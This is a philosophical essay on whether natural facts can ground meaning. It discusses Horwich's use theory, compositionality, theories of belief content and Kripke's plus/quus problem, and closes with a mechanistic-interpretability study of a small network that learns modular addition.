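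The method also has to separate the basic law from the many other facts about how people use a word. Katzav reports that Fodor and Ernest LePore object to use theories on the grounds that every discovery would change the meaning of a word, because it leads people to accept a sentence they did not accept before. Horwich replies that only the use property that explains the others constitutes the meaning. When people discover that dogs can detect some illnesses by smell, they accept new sentences about dogs, but the law that explains why they accept "That's a dog" can stay the same.

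These separate laws can depend on each other. Horwich allows that some meanings come in groups, so that a language can have a word with one of them only if it has words with all the others. The law for each word in such a group would mention how people use it in relation to the rest, but each word would still have its own, different law. This partly answers the worry, raised by Davidson's and McDowell's view of language, that use might fix the contents of many expressions only together. "Bachelor" can have its own base fact even if that fact involves "unmarried" and "man".

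### Does the law explain how people use the word?

Laws are chosen for their explanatory power, so there is no reason to choose one that fails to explain ordinary use. Macarthur thinks that the law for "red" fails in this way. Speakers may call something red without having the visual experience that the law mentions, as with the red things in the dark, the ink that looks black in the bottle, and a stolen car whose original red paint is now under a coat of green. Macarthur wonders whether any word has a core use that explains the rest, especially as Quine argued that no sharp boundary separates the meaning of a word from general information about the things it applies to.

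Katzav responds to similar examples from Alexander Miller, another critic of Horwich. To cover things in the dark, Katzav suggests a different law: people apply a colour word when they know or believe that a thing would clearly have that colour in the best conditions for judging it. This law would also cover the ink, if we count being on paper as the best condition for judging ink. It does not cover the car, which would look green in any good light, but the speaker may be talking about the car's original colour.

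But a naturalist cannot use the new law unchanged, because it mentions knowledge and belief, which are themselves representational. It also relies on optimal conditions again, though only for colours. Horwich's original law avoids belief only if accepting a sentence does not itself involve belief. Katzav points out that Horwich uses "accepts" to mean "believes". According to Vignolo, acceptance is meant to be non-semantic. So Horwich needs to describe accepting a sentence as something that people or their brains do with a string of sounds or symbols, whatever the string means.

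Other examples are less serious problems for Horwich's account. A liar who says "That's blue" of something that isn't blue departs from the law for "blue". Katzav argues that the law still helps to explain what liars say, because they want to sound as if they were following it. Someone who says "If the mousepad is blue, it is coloured" isn't saying that anything is blue. Katzav explains why we accept this sentence by combining the laws for "blue" and "coloured". The circumstances in which we accept that a thing is blue are among those in which we accept that it is coloured.

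Katzav has a different objection, based on conjecture. Suppose a chemist conjectures that a flask contains phlogiston, the substance that burning things were once supposed to give off. In conjecturing this, the chemist does not accept it, and the law for "phlogiston" covers only acceptance. Yet the word's meaning affects whether the conjecture is appropriate. Katzav says the same about guesses, suspicions, jokes and flirtation. Conjecture is not just tentative acceptance either, since someone can conjecture that a hypothesis is true because it is better than its rivals, without accepting that it is even likely.

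Katzav is surely right that conjecturing a sentence is not accepting it, but the conclusion seems too strong. The liar does not accept the sentence either, yet Katzav allows that the law explains the lie indirectly, and it could explain the conjecture in a similar way. The chemist is proposing a sentence for testing, and the conditions in which people would accept it help determine what would count as a test. Flirtation and jokes may be harder to explain, though a joke about phlogiston in an empty flask presumably depends on what people would expect to find if the sentence were true.

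Katzav also argues that meaning cannot consist of our dispositions to use words, because in common sense meaning helps to explain those dispositions. For example, we might explain why a cautious person only conjectures something that a bolder person accepts by citing their characters and the meaning of the words. Katzav adds that dispositions to accept, to conjecture and to joke need something to coordinate them, as the corps of an army need a single command, and that none of these dispositions coordinates all the others.

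Horwich can answer part of this. One disposition can explain many other uses of a word without explaining itself, so it isn't circular to say that the basic law constitutes the meaning and explains the other uses. The answer fails if meaning must also explain why people have the basic disposition. Katzav thinks common sense requires this, but also thinks it is premature to hold theories of meaning to common sense. Horwich could give up that requirement, but not the idea that meaning explains most of what we do with words, because the search for base facts depends on that idea.

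### Speakers who don't follow the law

A law may also fail to fit people who plainly understand the word. Speaks mentions philosophers who think nothing is really coloured. They mean what the rest of us mean by "red", but do not accept "That is red" when they look at a tomato. Horwich suggests that they follow a conditional law about what to accept if there are red things. Speaks asks about someone who thinks red things are impossible.

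Other speakers know too little to follow the law for a word. Someone might think of water only as a refreshing drink that comes in bottles and never consider its underlying nature. Blind people use "red", and people with no scientific education use "electron". On Horwich's theory, such speakers defer to others who do follow the law. Speaks finds it hard to say what deferring is. If it means applying a word whenever the experts do, then someone who defers cannot think that the experts are mostly wrong. If it means intending to use a word with the experts' meaning, it is not enough, because intending to use a German word as Germans do does not make someone competent with it. An intention with that content would also need a naturalistic explanation.

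Speaks also sees no obvious way to give proper names laws of any of the four types. A perceptual law might work for the name of a friend, but not for most names. Kripke's account of names suggests a reason. It separates the event that introduces a name from the later process by which speakers pass it on, and speakers may keep using the name with the same reference even though they could not recognise its bearer. Horwich, by contrast, looks for the base fact in what some group of speakers is disposed to do at the time. Speaks suggests that Horwich's theory may explain how words first get their meaning better than it explains how they keep it.

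If so, the base fact for a name would include the name's history. A piecemeal account allows this, since each content may have whatever non-semantic base fact explains it. The objection is to Horwich's proposal that every base fact is a present regularity in what people accept. That proposal is itself a general theory, though not one about a relation between words and things.

### Deflationary about truth but not about meaning

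Macarthur has a related objection to calling Horwich's theory of meaning "deflationary". The theory is compatible with deflationism about truth, but so is Newton's theory of gravity, and nobody calls that a deflationary theory of gravity. Horwich's theory reduces meanings to natural properties that are supposed to cause what people say. Macarthur thinks a real deflationist about meaning would challenge the question "What is meaning?", as Horwich challenges the question "What is truth?"

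Macarthur is right about the label, but Horwich has a reason to treat meaning and truth differently. Meaning helps to explain why people utter the sentences they do, so a naturalist needs to know which natural property is responsible. Horwich thinks truth has no comparable explanatory role. This does make only half of his account modest. He asks for no theory of how words relate to things, but he does require a law governing the use of each descriptive word, and he has offered few such laws.

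Chateaubriand (2008), in *Deflationism*, attacks the modest half. Horwich's essay was a response to Chateaubriand's view that we should treat intentionality as a basic notion in semantics, and Chateaubriand replies that any fault in the deflationary account of truth carries over to aboutness. The alleged fault concerns sentences that are neither true nor false. Chateaubriand counts "Sherlock Holmes is tall" as one, because Holmes doesn't exist. But "'Sherlock Holmes is tall' is true" is false, since it ascribes truth to a sentence that isn't true. So the two sentences are not equivalent, though the deflationist's schema implies that they are.

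Horwich avoids the problem partly by counting every sentence that isn't true as false. Chateaubriand objects that this hides the difference between ordinary false sentences and sentences with empty names. If "Frege was tall" is false, then "Frege was not tall" is true, but neither "Sherlock Holmes is tall" nor "Sherlock Holmes is not tall" is true. Horwich also borrows a device of Quine's that replaces an empty name such as "Pegasus" with a predicate, "pegasizes". Chateaubriand replies that "pegasizes" is not really a predicate, because it has no conditions of application.

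The examples may force Horwich to revise the schema for sentences and to say more about names, but they do not obviously affect "dog". The conditional "if a word means DOG, it is true of dogs" contains no empty name, and a parallel conditional for "unicorn" correctly implies that the word is true of nothing.

Chateaubriand also thinks Horwich's question is too narrow. Michael Tomasello's *Origins of Human Communication* (2008) traces language back to pointing and pantomime, and to the ability to form joint intentions and attend to things together. Chateaubriand considers this a naturalistic approach to intentionality, and it is naturalistic in that it treats intentionality as part of animal life. But it explains language by intentions and attention, which are already about things, so it does not provide the non-semantic base facts Horwich wants.

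Still, pointing is a difficulty for a theory whose laws all concern the acceptance of sentences, because a child who points at a dog need not be accepting any sentence, at least not one in a public language. Horwich thinks the most promising approach to mental content is Fodor's idea that thoughts are "sentences in the head". If Fodor is right, the child may be accepting an inner sentence, and the use theory could apply to the words of that sentence as it does to "dog".

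## The belief that Mars rotates: endlessly many contents

English has a finite vocabulary, so a theorist could in principle find a separate base fact for every word. But someone can believe that Mars rotates, that Mars rotates slowly, that Anna believes that Mars rotates slowly, and so on without limit, so a list with one base fact for each belief would never end.

### Field on believing

Hartry Field turned from truth to belief in "Mental Representation" (1978). Moran's *Brentano's Thesis* (1996) quotes Field's statement of the problem, which Field attributes to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. Believing appears to relate people to propositions, which are not linguistic. A materialist who accepts this must show that the relation is not "irreducibly mental". According to Field, Brentano thought nobody could show this and concluded that materialism is false. Moran argues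 that Brentano never held that materialism is false, or that intentionality relates people to propositions, but the problem doesn't depend on who first raised it.

The problem would disappear if "believes that Mars rotates" were a single unstructured predicate, in which "Mars" occurred only by an accident of spelling, as "cat" occurs in "cattle". Believing that Mars rotates would then be a property of a person, like having a headache, and a materialist could look for the brain state or the pattern of causes and effects that constitutes it. There would be no relation between people and propositions to reduce. Believing that Venus rotates would be a separate property with its own explanation, so the account would be as piecemeal as possible.

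Field rejects this way out, and there are good reasons to. If belief predicates had no parts, each would be a new word to learn, and we could not understand a report of an unfamiliar belief the first time we heard it. A person who can believe that Mars rotates and that Venus is hot can also believe that Venus rotates. If the properties of having these three beliefs had nothing in common, this pattern would be a coincidence. It is also hard to see how a finite brain could be capable of endlessly many unrelated states.

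Field's alternative splits believing in two:

*X believes that p if and only if X stores some sentence S as a belief, and S means that p.*

S is a sentence, or something like one, in X's brain. X stores S as a belief, roughly, when S is available to guide reasoning and action as beliefs do, and a psychologist could describe this without mentioning what S means. The first half of Field's formula is the same for every belief, but a piecemeal theorist can accept it because it relates the believer to a sentence in the head, not to Mars. (Stephen Stich, in the chapter *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, notes that relational accounts of belief generally relate the believer either to a proposition or to a mental sentence.) The second half still needs an explanation, which Field hoped to give with Tarski's rules and a physical theory of what the inner words refer to.

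### Building a sentence's meaning from its words

Horwich has a way to explain the second half without a theory of reference. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Horwich explains it by identifying a sentence's meaning with what he calls its construction property. "Mars rotates", the Italian "Marte gira" and the German "Mars rotiert" all result from applying a word that means ROTATES to a word that means MARS. According to Horwich, that is all it takes for them to mean MARS ROTATES.

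Let U1 and U2 be whatever facts about use give the two English words their meanings:

1. "Mars" means MARS because it has U1.
2. "Rotates" means ROTATES because it has U2.
3. "Mars rotates" results from applying "rotates" to "Mars".
4. So "Mars rotates" means MARS ROTATES because it results from applying a word with U2 to a word with U1.

To get "Mars rotates slowly" we need only one more base fact, U3, for "slowly". Applying a word with U3 to a word with U2 produces a complex predicate, which we then apply to a word with U1. Even without adverbs, ten names and ten simple predicates produce a hundred sentences and need only twenty base facts.

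If there are sentences in the head, the same method works for belief. A person believes that Mars rotates if they store, as a belief, an inner sentence formed by applying one word to another, each with its own base fact. The truth condition then follows from the deflationist's schema, by which a sentence that means that Mars rotates is true if and only if Mars rotates.

Horwich presents this as an alternative to Davidson's view. Davidson thought we could deduce the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words only by treating sentence meanings as truth conditions and word meanings as conditions of reference. Horwich objects that truth conditions are too coarse to be meanings, because "Water is falling from the sky" and "H2O is falling from the sky" are true in the same possible circumstances but differ in meaning.

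The proposal also conflicts with a well-known series of papers by Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore. They argued that a word's meaning can't be its use, because the uses of the words in a sentence do not determine the basic use of the sentence. Horwich replies that this argument relies on a Uniformity Assumption, namely that whatever kind of property gives a word its meaning must also give a sentence its meaning. He rejects it, holding that "Mars rotates" needs no law of its own, even though "Mars" has its meaning because of a law about how people use it.

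Horwich's laws for words, such as the one for "bachelor", are about sentences, but this does not make his account circular. "Bachelor" gets its meaning from the way people accept a certain string of words. The meaning of that string then depends on the meanings of its words, like that of any other sentence.

So this account is only partly piecemeal. The words have separate base facts, but a general rule extends them to sentences. That rule relates a sentence to its words and their arrangement, not to Mars. A theorist can therefore explain endlessly many contents with a finite list and this rule, without appealing to a relation R between representations and the things they represent.

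### Whether the explanation is too thin

Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, concede that Horwich is strictly right that any theory of word meaning is compatible with compositionality, if we assume only that the meanings of sentences depend on words and structure. But they think we know much more than that about sentences, and that this further knowledge constrains theories of word meaning.

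For example, anyone who can think that John snores and that flounders swim can also think that flounders snore and that John swims. Fodor and Lepore explain this by saying that a word means the same in every sentence. Many psychologists take a concept to be a stereotype, and this explanation counts against that view, because the stereotype of a swimming flounder involves fins and the stereotype of a swimming person does not. As Fodor and Lepore point out, the argument doesn't need the Uniformity Assumption, but Horwich can still accept the argument. "Rotates" has U2 whether we apply it to Mars or to a wheel, so his base facts, unlike stereotypes, stay the same from one sentence to another.

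Fodor and Lepore have a separate argument for uniformity. Almost no one understands "dogs bark" without understanding "dogs" and "bark". They infer that the meaning of the sentence contains the meanings of the words as parts, and they regard this as a very strong form of uniformity. The inference is plausible, but a whole can differ in kind from its parts, as a wall differs from its bricks. Horwich's construction property for "dogs bark" already includes the meanings of both words, so it can explain why people who understand the sentence understand the words, even though the sentence has no basic law of use.

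Fodor and Lepore are more successful against Horwich's view of understanding. In 1997 Horwich claimed that a person who knows what the words mean and how they fit together understands the sentence "automatically and without further ado". They offer the sentence "Dogs dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which uses "dog" as both a noun and a verb. A reader can know what each word means, and even have the grammatical structure written out, and still be baffled. They compare this with a bank account. If someone starts with three dollars, deposits two and withdraws one, the balance is four dollars, but a person can know all three facts without having worked out the balance. So understanding a sentence may require an inference. This is a problem for Horwich's account of what people do when they understand, but those three facts alone still make the balance four dollars, and the sentence's construction alone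 may still give it its meaning.

Heck argues in *Is Compositionality a Trivial Principle?* that Horwich's theory explains nothing. Heck constructs a parody in which the basic parts of a sentence are the letters of the alphabet and the space. The letter "d" means whatever "d" means, likewise for the other characters, and the meaning of a string is a function of the meanings of its characters. We can then derive that "dogs bark" means what it does, because a suitable function must exist as long as no two sentences have the same parts in the same order. For the same reason, we could treat "catatonic" as a compound of "cat", "a" and "tonic". Heck adds that Horwich's claim about what constitutes a sentence's meaning is consistent with "dogs bark" meaning that Oregon is in Ohio, but says that none of this shows the claim to be false.

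The parody does show that Horwich needs some way to tell which parts of a sentence matter. He has one if his laws of use work as he intends. A law for "dog", unlike any law for the letter "d", would help explain when people accept "Dogs bark". Likewise, the law for "cat" doesn't explain how people use "catatonic". But then nearly all of the explanation depends on the laws for words, and Horwich has stated very few of them. He can rule out the Oregon meaning only by relying on the schema for "true" and on our use of "DOGS BARK" as a name for what our own sentence means. Anyone who doubts the deflationary view of truth will find this unsatisfying.

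The most difficult examples come from linguistics. Pietroski, in *The Undeflated Domain of Semantics*, grants that there is a thin sense in which Horwich explains compositionality, but denies that this is all a theory of meaning has to explain. If John ran slowly, then John ran. Every speaker of English knows this, and many linguists explain it by analysing the sentences as claims about events:

- "John ran slowly" means that there was an event that John was the agent of, that was a running, and that was slow.
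- "John ran" means that there was an event that John was the agent of and that was a running.

We can infer the second sentence from the first by dropping a clause. Horwich can say only that each sentence means what its words and structure make it mean, which doesn't explain why one follows from the other. Pietroski gives many more examples. "John is eager to please" and "John is easy to please" look alike, but in the first John pleases others, and in the second others please him. If every kid swam, then every tall kid swam, but if most kids swam, it doesn't follow that most tall kids did.

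Horwich can't dismiss these facts as outside his subject, because they concern inferences people draw, and he criticises mainstream semantics for paying little attention to those. He could try to build these inferences into the laws for words. The law for "and" already consists of inferences, so the law for "slowly" might include the tendency to infer "John ran" from "John ran slowly". But "quickly" and "quietly" allow the same inference. With a separate law for each adverb, we could explain each inference but not why the adverbs behave alike, just as explaining each element's valence separately would have left the similarities between elements unexplained.

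Pietroski is right that Horwich owes a further explanation, and it will have to be general. Something that adverbs of this kind have in common, or something about how they combine with verbs, must allow us to drop them. But this is uniformity within a grammatical category. It does not require one relation to link "slowly" to slow events, "Mars" to Mars and "seven" to the number seven. Pietroski even mentions in a note that one might wonder whether theories of this kind need to be theories of truth, though he knows of no alternative as deflationary as Horwich's.

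### Whether having a content is a relation

Field's problem began with the assumption that believing relates a person to a proposition. Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019), in *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, describe this as the standard view. On this view, Carla's belief that Oscar snores has two components, the relation of believing and the proposition that Oscar snores. McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, argues against the view but traces it to Gottlob Frege in 1892 and says it has dominated the subject since.

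Even if the standard view is correct, it doesn't establish a strongly relational account. Inferring that the base fact must also be a relation would commit what Horwich calls the constitution fallacy. An inner sentence might express the proposition that Mars rotates because of how it is built from words with U1 and U2. A proposition is also usually taken to be an abstract object, so it cannot cause anything in a brain as a planet can. A theorist who hopes that R is some kind of causal relation will have to connect the belief with Mars first and with the proposition only indirectly.

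Trueman (2018), in *The Prenective View of Propositional Content*, denies that the content of a belief is an object at all. On the standard view, "Simon believes that Sharon is funny" divides like this:

*[Simon] believes [that Sharon is funny]*

The second bracket contains a term that refers to a proposition, just as "Simon" refers to Simon. Trueman moves one word:

*[Simon] believes that [Sharon is funny]*

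Now the second bracket contains a sentence, which we use to express the content of the belief. "Believes that" has a name on its left and a sentence on its right, and Trueman calls such an expression a prenective. This would give Field's materialist another option. The belief report has parts, so we can understand new reports, but it doesn't relate Simon to a proposition.

On Trueman's view, the formula *x represents y if and only if xRy* does not work, at least for whole beliefs, because there is no object to take the place of *y*. But a naturalist who wants a single theory could replace the formula with something like "x represents that p if and only if, in good conditions, x occurs only when p". Although this principle would face the usual problems with good conditions, it would cover every belief without mentioning a relation to propositions. So a piecemeal theorist who refutes the relational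 formula has not yet refuted every general theory.

Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, compare three views in the form of a dialogue. On what they call the Naive View, to think about Justin Bieber is to stand in a relation to the singer himself. This view has difficulty with thoughts about things that do not exist. Thinking of Santa Claus as jolly is different from thinking of Pegasus as jolly, but there is no Santa Claus or Pegasus to be related to. A strongly relational account has the same difficulty if R has to hold between a thought and an ordinary object.

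The Abstract Contents View avoids this by relating thinkers to abstract entities, which exist whether or not Santa Claus does. One character in the dialogue suggests that causation, natural function or structural similarity could underlie the relation. Of the three views, this one is the most promising for someone who wants a single R. But another character objects that it is mysterious how a relation to something outside space and time could affect what a person thinks or does next.

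On the Aspect View, a content is a feature of the mental state itself, so thinking about Bieber is thinking in a certain way. According to Moran, the later Brentano held such a view, although Field attributes to him a relation to propositions. The view has trouble explaining structure. Suppose that someone sees a red triangle next to a blue square. If this consists in representing redly, triangularly, bluely and squarely, it is no different from seeing a red square next to a blue triangle. The view's defender replies, fairly, that everyone must explain how the parts of a content fit together. Horwich's construction properties are one attempt to do so, since they include the arrangement of the words as well as their meanings.

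The Aspect View suits a piecemeal account best, because a piecemeal base fact is a condition on the vehicle and need not involve the thing represented. But the view provides no base facts, and in the version discussed in the dialogue, contents are aspects of conscious experience, so a naturalist would also have to explain conscious experience. Its defender also admits that we need a further account of what makes a content true or false. The feature that guides a person's reasoning might, in principle, impose no condition on the world. So even if the content of the belief that Mars rotates is an aspect of a brain state, we still have to explain why the belief is true if and only if Mars rotates.

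## The plus sign: whether facts of use fix one meaning

If sentences get their contents from their words, a piecemeal account has to explain the contents of the words. "68 + 57 = 125" depends on the numerals, the equals sign and the plus sign, and each needs a base fact. The plus sign is the hardest to explain because it stands for a function that has a value for every pair of whole numbers, and people will only ever add a tiny fraction of those pairs. If no natural fact settles what the sign means for the rest, there is at least one content that a piecemeal account cannot explain.

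### An answer of 5

Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Anna has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic replies that, given what she has always meant by "+", she should have answered 5, because she may have meant quaddition:

*x quus y = x + y if x and y are both smaller than 57; otherwise x quus y = 5.*

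Every sum Anna has done fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. Ginsborg explains in *Going on as one ought* that, for Kripke, "125" is correct in two senses. It is the sum of 68 and 57, and it is the value, for those numbers, of the function Anna used "plus" to denote in the past. The sceptic accepts the first claim and asks which fact about Anna makes the second true, even granting that she perfectly remembers everything she has done and thought.

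Anna might say that she learned a general rule, such as counting two heaps together. The sceptic can then ask what made "count" mean counting rather than something that differs from it for large heaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists other candidates that Kripke rejects, including a mental image and a special experience of meaning addition. The sceptic concludes that no fact fixes what Anna or anyone else means, so nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this conclusion "insane and intolerable", but does not think we can escape it by finding the missing fact.

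Anna's dispositions rule out quaddition as defined above, because if someone had asked her for 68 + 57 a year ago, she would have said 125. But the sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for Anna ever to add.

### Numbers too large to add

Boghossian builds an argument on this second version. A number is inaccessible if it is too large for us to take in, even in a lifetime. A function is quus-like if it matches addition up to some inaccessible number and then diverges, for example by always giving 5. Infinitely many functions are quus-like. Boghossian concludes that if natural facts alone fix what "+" means, its meaning is indeterminate. This is a weaker conclusion than that of Kripke's sceptic, who holds that nobody means anything.

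According to the argument from explanation, the fact that Anna means addition by the plus sign seems to explain why she is disposed to say 125, even on an occasion when she keeps quiet. Since nothing explains itself, that fact about her meaning cannot be the disposition. Horwich's reply to Katzav is available here too, with a habit of adding column by column as the basic disposition. But if the meaning must also explain the habit, saying that the habit grounds the meaning would not help, because a meaning cannot explain the facts that ground it.

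The argument from error is about people like Ben, who regularly forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If Ben's dispositions fix what he means, 28 is the right answer to his question. To avoid this result, the theorist again needs to specify ideal conditions. Kripke notes that someone like Ben may make such mistakes even when well rested and in pleasant surroundings. Boghossian adds that other creatures may need different conditions. Jabba the Hutt might do arithmetic best in harsh light, with noise and little sleep, and could still mean addition. So meaning addition can't be the same property as being disposed to give sums when rested and undisturbed.

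This is a good objection to a single identity for all creatures, but a piecemeal theorist can say that different facts give the sign its meaning for Anna and for Jabba, as long as each fact is sufficient. Boghossian accepts that neither argument threatens supervenience.

The argument from finitude does threaten it. Anna has no disposition to answer a question about an inaccessible number with the sum or 5, because she would die before she grasped the question. All her dispositions therefore fit the quus-like functions as well as addition. If her dispositions were the only facts that mattered, nothing would make addition the correct interpretation.

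A relational theorist is no better off than a piecemeal one. The same natural facts would have to make the relation R link "+" to addition and not to any quus-like function. The problem may also extend beyond arithmetic. Boghossian points out that "dog" applies to every possible dog and to nothing else, so it too covers infinitely many cases, but he leaves open whether the whole argument carries over.

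### More powerful adders and rules in the brain

Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary objects have endless dispositions too. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps Anna is disposed in the same way to give the sums of inaccessible numbers. But we only have to imagine moving the glass for it to break there, whereas Anna might need a brain the size of the universe to add those numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that she could also beat Magnus Carlsen with such a brain, but that this hardly means she has the potential to become world chess champion.

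Kripke objected to such idealisations because nobody knows what people with enlarged brains would say. They might go insane. Boghossian thinks this shows only that we can't yet assert the idealised claim. He offers a better objection, which is that the claim is about the dispositions people would have with enlarged brains rather than the ones they have now. A Volkswagen Golf with the power of a Ferrari would overtake a Bentley, but that doesn't show what the Golf can do now. We may imagine Anna sober and rested, but we must leave her mental powers roughly as they are.

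C. B. Martin and John Heil suggest that Anna's mastery of addition is ready for numbers of any size, and that separate limits, such as those of her memory, prevent her from using it on all of them. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has a table of instructions that determines which function it computes, however much tape it has to write on. Column addition similarly needs only 200 elementary sums, one for each pair of digits with or without a carried 1, to add numbers of any length. In *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, Podlaskowski (2012) notes that philosophers often think that grounding meaning in dispositions to complete simple tasks like these avoids the finitude problem.

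Boghossian objects that we still have to say which rule a piece of brain is following, since it too will eventually break down. Edward Stabler gives the example of a wire that puts out as many electrical pulses as it receives, and so computes the identity function, which returns every number unchanged. If the wire fails after 57 pulses, we would normally say that it computed the identity function until it broke. But someone could decide that stopping after 57 pulses is normal for this device. The wire would then be computing a function that gives 0 for every number above 57, and it would be malfunctioning if it kept conducting. On this view, a machine computes a function only relative to what its designer counts as normal. Nobody designed Anna's brain, and natural selection can hardly have favoured one treatment of inaccessible numbers over another.

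This seems too quick. The wire's conductivity explains every pulse that gets through, and something else, such as overheating, explains the failure. That difference exists whether or not anyone designed the wire. Similarly, Anna's way of handling columns explains her answers, while exhaustion and death explain why the answers stop. Nothing about her would explain an answer of 5. Horwich tells us to look for the fact that best explains how people use a word, and by that test her procedure is a good candidate for the base fact of "+". We still need to explain why this procedure should make the sign mean the function she would compute if she could continue for ever.

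### Beyond dispositions

Boghossian also considers other natural facts. Anna is disposed to check her work and to insist on one answer to each question, but these dispositions run out at the same point as her disposition to add. Her causal history connects her with many things, but it is hard to see how it could connect her with a function on numbers. She might defer to mathematicians, but they are finite too.

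David Lewis suggested that some meanings are more natural than others. Someone who adds goes on in the same way as the numbers get bigger, whereas someone who quadds does something different after a certain point. If the right interpretation of a word is the most natural one that fits its use, "+" means addition. Likewise, "green" means green and not *grue*, which applies to things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Lewis already needed naturalness to explain what laws of nature are, so he didn't introduce it just to answer the sceptic.

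Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both the properties in scientific laws and functions on numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses for naturalness. This second objection seems less serious, because the fact that fixes a meaning need not be the evidence by which the speaker knows it. But a piecemeal theorist who adopts Lewis's solution can no longer rely only on a list of separate base facts. Even if a preference for natural meanings is not a single relation R, it is a general principle that applies to every word and depends on the things a word might represent as well as on how people use it.

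### What the replies give up

Soames, Jared Warren and Horwich all deny that natural facts leave the meaning of "+" open. Soames accuses Kripke of using "determine" in two senses. In the first sense, natural facts determine the meaning if someone who knew them could work it out by reasoning alone. Kripke may be right that no natural facts determine meaning in this sense, but we have no reason to think they must. In the second sense, the natural facts need only necessitate the meaning. Perhaps they must do that, but Kripke has not shown that they don't.

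Boghossian largely accepts this as a criticism of Kripke, but uses the argument from finitude against necessitation itself. Soames allows that dispositions may not be enough, but is still confident that Anna means addition and that some non-intentional facts determine this. That confidence may be reasonable, but it does not explain why she means addition, which a base fact was supposed to do.

Warren (2020) proposes a base fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his proposal is that Anna means addition because she is stably disposed to answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with her general thinking, so she is not drunk, exhausted or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of answers that are not the sum to answers that are tends towards zero as she faces more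 questions. The account therefore allows for occasional mistakes without mentioning meaning.

The encyclopedia entry objects that Anna could have this disposition while meaning some other function and answering incorrectly. Warren can reply that this is impossible if the disposition constitutes meaning addition. The difficulty with inaccessible numbers is harder to answer. Whenever Anna can answer, addition and the quus-like function give the same result, so the disposition as described is equally a disposition to quadd. Warren needs a reason to call it a disposition to add, and may have to look for one in her procedure or in the naturalness of addition.

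Horwich rejects the sceptic's example, in which foreigners use an undefined word, "quus", exactly as we use "plus", although "quus" is true of different triples of inaccessible numbers. According to Vignolo's *Horwich and Miller on Dispositionalist Theories of Meaning*, Horwich sees only two ways this difference could arise. The foreigners might have defined "quus" using a word that means the same as "plus", or they might be able to compute with larger numbers than we can and treat those numbers differently. Either way, they would not use "quus" exactly as we use "plus". Horwich concludes that the sceptic has merely assumed that two words with the same use can be true of different things.

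It follows that no human could mean a quus-like function by an undefined word. Boghossian finds this peculiar and asks what makes addition special. Horwich can answer that we pick out quus-like functions by making an exception to addition, and that people who had a word for the exception would use it differently. Alexander Miller objects that an undefined word might still have a complex meaning. Vignolo replies that this objection again assumes the words can differ in what they are true of without differing in use.

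Horwich's reply is consistent, but Vignolo points out that it requires meaning to come before truth conditions, so anyone who thinks a word's meaning consists in its contribution to truth conditions will reject it. The reply also leaves Horwich unable to say why our use of "+" constitutes the meaning plus rather than a quus-like one.

Boghossian agrees that explanations must end somewhere, but does not think they can plausibly end here. He compares Anna to a photographer who says "Stand over there!" On Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness, these words pick out a region with an exact boundary. Stephen Schiffer objected that nothing about the speaker seems able to fix that boundary, and Boghossian likewise thinks that nothing about Anna seems able to fix addition as what she means. But countless boundaries would suit the photographer equally well, whereas addition stands out among the functions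 that fit Anna's answers, because it is the one her procedure would yield if it never stopped.

Other philosophers accept that natural facts cannot explain meaning and conclude that meaning cannot be explained in more basic terms. Kripke complained that this leaves the state of meaning addition by "plus" "completely mysterious". Boghossian is somewhat sympathetic to the view, at least for the contents of thoughts. On this view, meaning is determinate, but neither relational nor piecemeal accounts can explain it in natural terms.

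### Adding with only 113 numbers

The problem of inaccessible numbers does not arise for a machine that adds within a small, closed set. To add modulo 113, we add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. Kripke's sum becomes 125 − 113 = 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small neural network on 30% of these pairs and tested it on the others. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. By examining its weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned to add by rotation:

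1. The network converts each number into a rotation. If 113 steps make a full turn, 68 becomes a turn of 68 steps.
2. It combines the two rotations. A turn of 68 steps and another of 57 make 125 steps, which is one full turn and 12 steps.
3. It gives each possible answer *c* a score by turning back *c* steps. The closer this comes to the starting point, the higher the score, so 12 wins.

In the mathematics, a number *a* becomes the sine and cosine of *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. The network combines *a* and *b* by means of identities such as

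*cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)*

and the score for *c* is based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is greatest when *c* is the correct answer. The network uses five values of *k* and adds up the results, which makes the correct answer stand out from the others. These five cosines account for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its performance much worse, while removing all the others improved it.

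The argument from finitude does not apply to this network. Any rival to addition modulo 113 must give a different answer for at least one of the 12,769 pairs, and we can give the network that pair and see what it answers. The argument from explanation is also much weaker here. If the network's adding consists in this mechanism, we can explain why it is disposed to answer 12 without using the disposition to explain itself.

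The mechanism can vary between networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work by Zhong and colleagues, who called the rotation method the "clock" and found that networks can also learn another method, the "pizza", or use several methods in parallel. A piecemeal account can allow for this, just as it can for different base facts in Anna and in Jabba.

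The argument from error still applies. If the network gave a wrong answer for one pair of numbers, its answers alone would suggest that it was computing a slightly different function without any mistakes. The mechanism gives us some reason to call the answer an error if the rotations favour the correct number and some remnant of memorised answers interferes. But when Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation, they judged the effect by comparing the network's output with the correct sums. Because those tests already assume a standard of correctness, they cannot establish it.

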